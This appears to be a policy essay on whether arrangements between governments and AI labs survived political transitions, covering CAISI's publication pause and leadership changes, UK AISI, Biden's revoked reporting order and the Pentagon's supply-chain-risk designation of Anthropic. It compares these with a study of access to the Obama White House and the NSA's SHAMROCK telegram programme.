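On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as a pause while the government implemented Trump's new order. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing the results inside government. The White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the report. She told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

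Later accounts made the pause sound permanent. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had released on 16 July. NIST also has guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing, and an item on GLM-5.3, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released in August. A draft on how to measure the help that AI gives its users is open for public comment until February 2027.

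The reports of a ban are consistent with the later publications if the pause was short, or if officials exempted research guidance and work on Chinese models. They had a political reason to exempt the work on Chinese models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish where possible. Budd (2026) praised its reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models for helping American businesses avoid unsafe products.

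Still, the public seems to have been learning less about American models even before June 2026. In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published detailed results from tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but CAISI's best-known evaluations under Trump are of Chinese models. The reported order probably extended this change.

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models have become narrower too. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish its findings where appropriate. Khanna wrote in August 2026 that CAISI had reportedly dropped this subject from its latest reports. Even a recent, public plan approved by the same president didn't guarantee that the work would appear.

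An unpublished evaluation can remain in the Commerce Department's files, so the next government may well inherit it. Keeping it unpublished mainly hurts people outside government, who can't compare what a lab says about its model with what federal testers found.

### Washington in January 2025

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, is the closest the United States has come to a general requirement that AI labs report to the federal government. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protections against theft of the finished model, and the model's safety test results. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

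Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finished the rule. The requirement had lasted about 15 months. The reports were confidential, so it is hard to say how much officials learned from them.

OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their testing agreements with NIST's new AI Safety Institute, so the agreements stayed in place when Biden's order was revoked. But for several months it looked as though the institute itself might not survive. Vice President Vance's delegation to the Paris AI summit that February included none of its staff. Press reports then said that NIST was about to dismiss some 500 recent hires, a serious threat to the institute because it was barely a year old and almost all its staff were recent hires. In March, NIST dismissed only dozens of people.

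In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute and narrowed its task, with more attention to national security and foreign competitors. But Transformer cites two sources who said in 2026 that the unit was still testing and researching models as it had under Biden. Paul Christiano, whom the Biden administration had appointed, was still there.

The losses were real but fairly specific:

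- Labs no longer had to report anything to Commerce about a large training run.
- The Homeland Security Department ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including an AI safety board on which Altman and Amodei sat.
- The institute lost its first director, Elizabeth Kelly.
- NIST told outside researchers in its AI safety consortium to drop "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from their list of aims, according to Wired.

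Biden's order was the most formal of these arrangements and one of the easiest to end, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature. If the new administration had ended the testing agreements, it would have lost free access to unreleased models it wanted to know about.

### One institute under three British prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Keir Starmer kept the institute after Labour won the July 2024 election, as did Andy Burnham, who succeeded him in 2026.

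By convention, new British ministers can't read the papers of a previous government from a different party. The permanent civil servants who served that government can, and they decide what their new ministers need to know. So when the government changed in July 2024, much of what the labs had told Sunak's ministers reached the new government through the institute's staff. The institute's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak had appointed, also stayed on. The convention didn't apply when Burnham took over from Starmer, because they belong to the same party.

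In February 2025, Starmer's government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The US government made a similar change to its own institute four months later. Both institutes lasted partly because they concentrated on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which worry governments of the left and the right.

The new government also put more in writing, publishing memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July. Neither is legally binding. Labour's election manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies that make the most powerful models, but Starmer left office without passing them, and the informal arrangement continued after his government ended.

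An agreement between the two countries' institutes has held up fairly well too. The ministers who signed it in April 2024, Michelle Donelan and Gina Raimondo, had both left office by the end of January 2025, yet the institutes were still testing Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Cairncross's office still asked American labs that September to keep new models from the British. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came to light two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two versions of GPT-6. The institutes could still share Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could use, but the White House wanted to control access to the American models.

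### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic lost its main relationship with the military without any change of government. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and similar ones to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Anthropic's model for "any lawful purpose". It argued that Congress and the courts set the limits on what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own. Anthropic replied that models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI could do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered agencies to stop using its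 products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Congress had created to address foreign sabotage.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, so that designation remained in force.

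The court majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. Most frontier labs keep that ability, because they update their models and the safeguards around them. If other courts follow this reasoning, a lab that sells to the military will depend heavily on staying on good terms with the government.

Written terms did not protect the relationship. They may have caused the dispute to happen sooner, because they gave both sides specific wording to disagree about. That isn't necessarily bad, because if the limits had rested on an informal understanding between Amodei and a general, the Pentagon might have crossed them without telling him, and no court could have ruled on the matter.

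The break also affected some agencies more than others. It put Anthropic's nuclear work with the Energy Department under review, but the NSA was using Mythos within weeks of the label, and CAISI kept testing Anthropic's models. Most officials who needed to know what the models could do found a way to keep talking to the company.

### Who runs CAISI

CAISI's leadership was much less stable than its testing. After the White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, Chris Fall ran the centre for three months and then resigned. Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall too, but a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department hadn't made that clear when it praised his leadership in April, and a planned departure would normally have a successor ready. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for less than three weeks, took over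 as acting head.

By October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The White House was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials into White House offices, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his AI czar.

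Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could be an improvement for labs, because test results would reach the people who make decisions. In June, those people imposed export controls with little regard for CAISI's findings.

Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury an unwelcome result. The arrangement would also be fragile, because an informal line to Cairncross is useful only while he has his job, and the next president could end it without revoking anything. By then, a lab that had dealt only with the centre since 2024 would have worked with it under three names and at least four heads.

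### What investors thought access was worth

Obama's visitor logs made it possible to measure how a change of government affects well-connected companies. In *All the President's Friends* (2020), Jeffrey Brown and Jiekun Huang matched the entries from 2009 to 2015 with the names of executives at large American companies and found that a company's shares tended to do better than expected around the time its executives met senior officials.

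The same study found that in the three days after Donald Trump won the November 2016 election, shares in companies that had visited Obama's White House did about 0.8% worse than shares in similar companies that hadn't. For a company worth $50 billion, that is a relative loss of $400 million. Most investors had expected Hillary Clinton to win and to keep many of Obama's people and policies, so the gap suggests they thought a company's access depended partly on who was in power.

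Trump's victory also changed expected policy, and the companies that visited Obama may have stood to gain from Obama's plans on health or energy. Brown and Huang controlled for industry, political donations and other differences, but they couldn't completely rule out this explanation. The result also reflects only what investors believed in the first three days. Some of these companies may have built contacts in the new administration soon afterwards, as the AI labs did by recruiting Trump's former officials.

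Still, the finding fits the AI cases, where knowing particular people became less valuable when those people lost power, but the testing agreements continued. The study could not be repeated for 2025 or 2026 because the White House isn't publishing the logs.

### Project SHAMROCK

An informal arrangement can also last too long. During the Second World War, military censors read telegrams to and from the United States. When the war ended in 1945, Army codebreakers asked the three main companies, RCA, ITT and Western Union, to keep supplying copies. The companies' lawyers warned that this was probably illegal, but the executives agreed on the condition that the government would protect them.

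No court order or statute supported the arrangement, so the companies wanted a senior official to assure them that they would not be prosecuted. In December 1947, Defense Secretary James Forrestal told executives that the president and the attorney general approved. He added that he could speak only for the current administration and couldn't bind his successors. When Forrestal left office in 1949, the companies promptly asked his successor, Louis Johnson, for the same assurance, and he gave it.

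The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found no sign that the companies asked again. They kept supplying telegrams as presidents and defence secretaries changed. The NSA, created in 1952, took over the programme, called SHAMROCK, and very few people there knew about it. Britt Snider, who investigated it for the committee, later recalled an NSA official explaining that the programme had simply continued without much attention from anyone.

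The codebreakers at first mainly wanted foreign governments' coded messages. In the 1960s the companies began storing telegrams on magnetic tape, which let the NSA search them by computer, and it looked for the names of American citizens, including anti-war activists. By the early 1970s its analysts were picking out about 150,000 messages a month to read. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended the programme in May 1975, after Congress began asking questions.

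The parallel with AI labs is loose, because the telegraph companies handed over their customers' private messages, while labs mostly show officials their own products. But SHAMROCK is a good reason not to assume that an arrangement is good because it lasts. At first, the companies had to ask each new secretary, who had to consider the arrangement and approve it. This was a useful check until everyone stopped asking and the arrangement became permanent.

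### What the lasting contacts had in common

| Arrangement | People who carried it on | Terms | Who wanted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Many of the testers | Signed agreements | Labs and government | Survived January 2025; the two sides later renegotiated |
| UK AISI | Chair and much of the staff | Voluntary agreements, some public | Labs and government | Continued under three prime ministers |
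| Reports under Biden's order | Commerce officials | Presidential order | Mainly the Biden administration | Ended in January 2025 |
| Homeland Security AI board | None of its members | Official charter | Unclear | Lost its members in January 2025 |
| Anthropic's Pentagon work | The same leaders on each side | Contract | Both, on different terms | Broke down in February 2026 |
| SHAMROCK | A few NSA officials | Spoken assurances | Mainly the NSA | Lasted from 1945 to 1975 |

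Written terms don't distinguish the arrangements that succeeded from those that failed. Biden's order, the Homeland Security board and the Pentagon contract all had them, and SHAMROCK had almost none. But written terms do help when a new government takes over. Because the testing agreements were written down, Trump's officials could read them, decide what they disliked and renegotiate, which is easier than starting again with a suspicious company.

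Staff continuity looks more important. In both countries the testers kept their jobs when the politicians changed, and they knew whom to call at each lab. Continuity isn't enough on its own, since the same people led Anthropic and the Pentagon throughout their dispute. A small staff is also vulnerable to a few departures. UK AISI can lose Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving from their full-time posts and still have a large team that knows the labs. CAISI is much smaller, and Christiano's recusal already keeps him from evaluating models.

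Money matters mostly because it pays for those people. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer. When the loan runs out, CAISI will lose a third of its current budget unless Congress or the administration replaces the money.

To survive a change of government, an arrangement also has to give each side something it wants. Labs get expert testing that they can mention to customers, and a friendly technical office to call when politicians are alarmed. Governments get to see models they could not build themselves. Biden's reporting rule gave the labs little in return, so few had a reason to defend it when Trump revoked it. But mutual need is not always enough, as Anthropic and the Pentagon found.

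Six cases are too few to show which of these factors matters most, especially since the cases differ in so many other ways. But they suggest that a contact is most likely to survive a change of government if it is in an office with its own staff and budget, doing work that both political parties want done.

Congress could strengthen CAISI on those points. No law currently defines its job. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June 2026, would define it and allow CAISI up to $20 million a year. A broader draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would allow $100 million. A president could not abolish a statutory office by signing an order, the way Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement. He could still leave it without a director, move its best people elsewhere or tell it not to publish, and Trump's administration has reportedly planned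 or done each of these in 2026.
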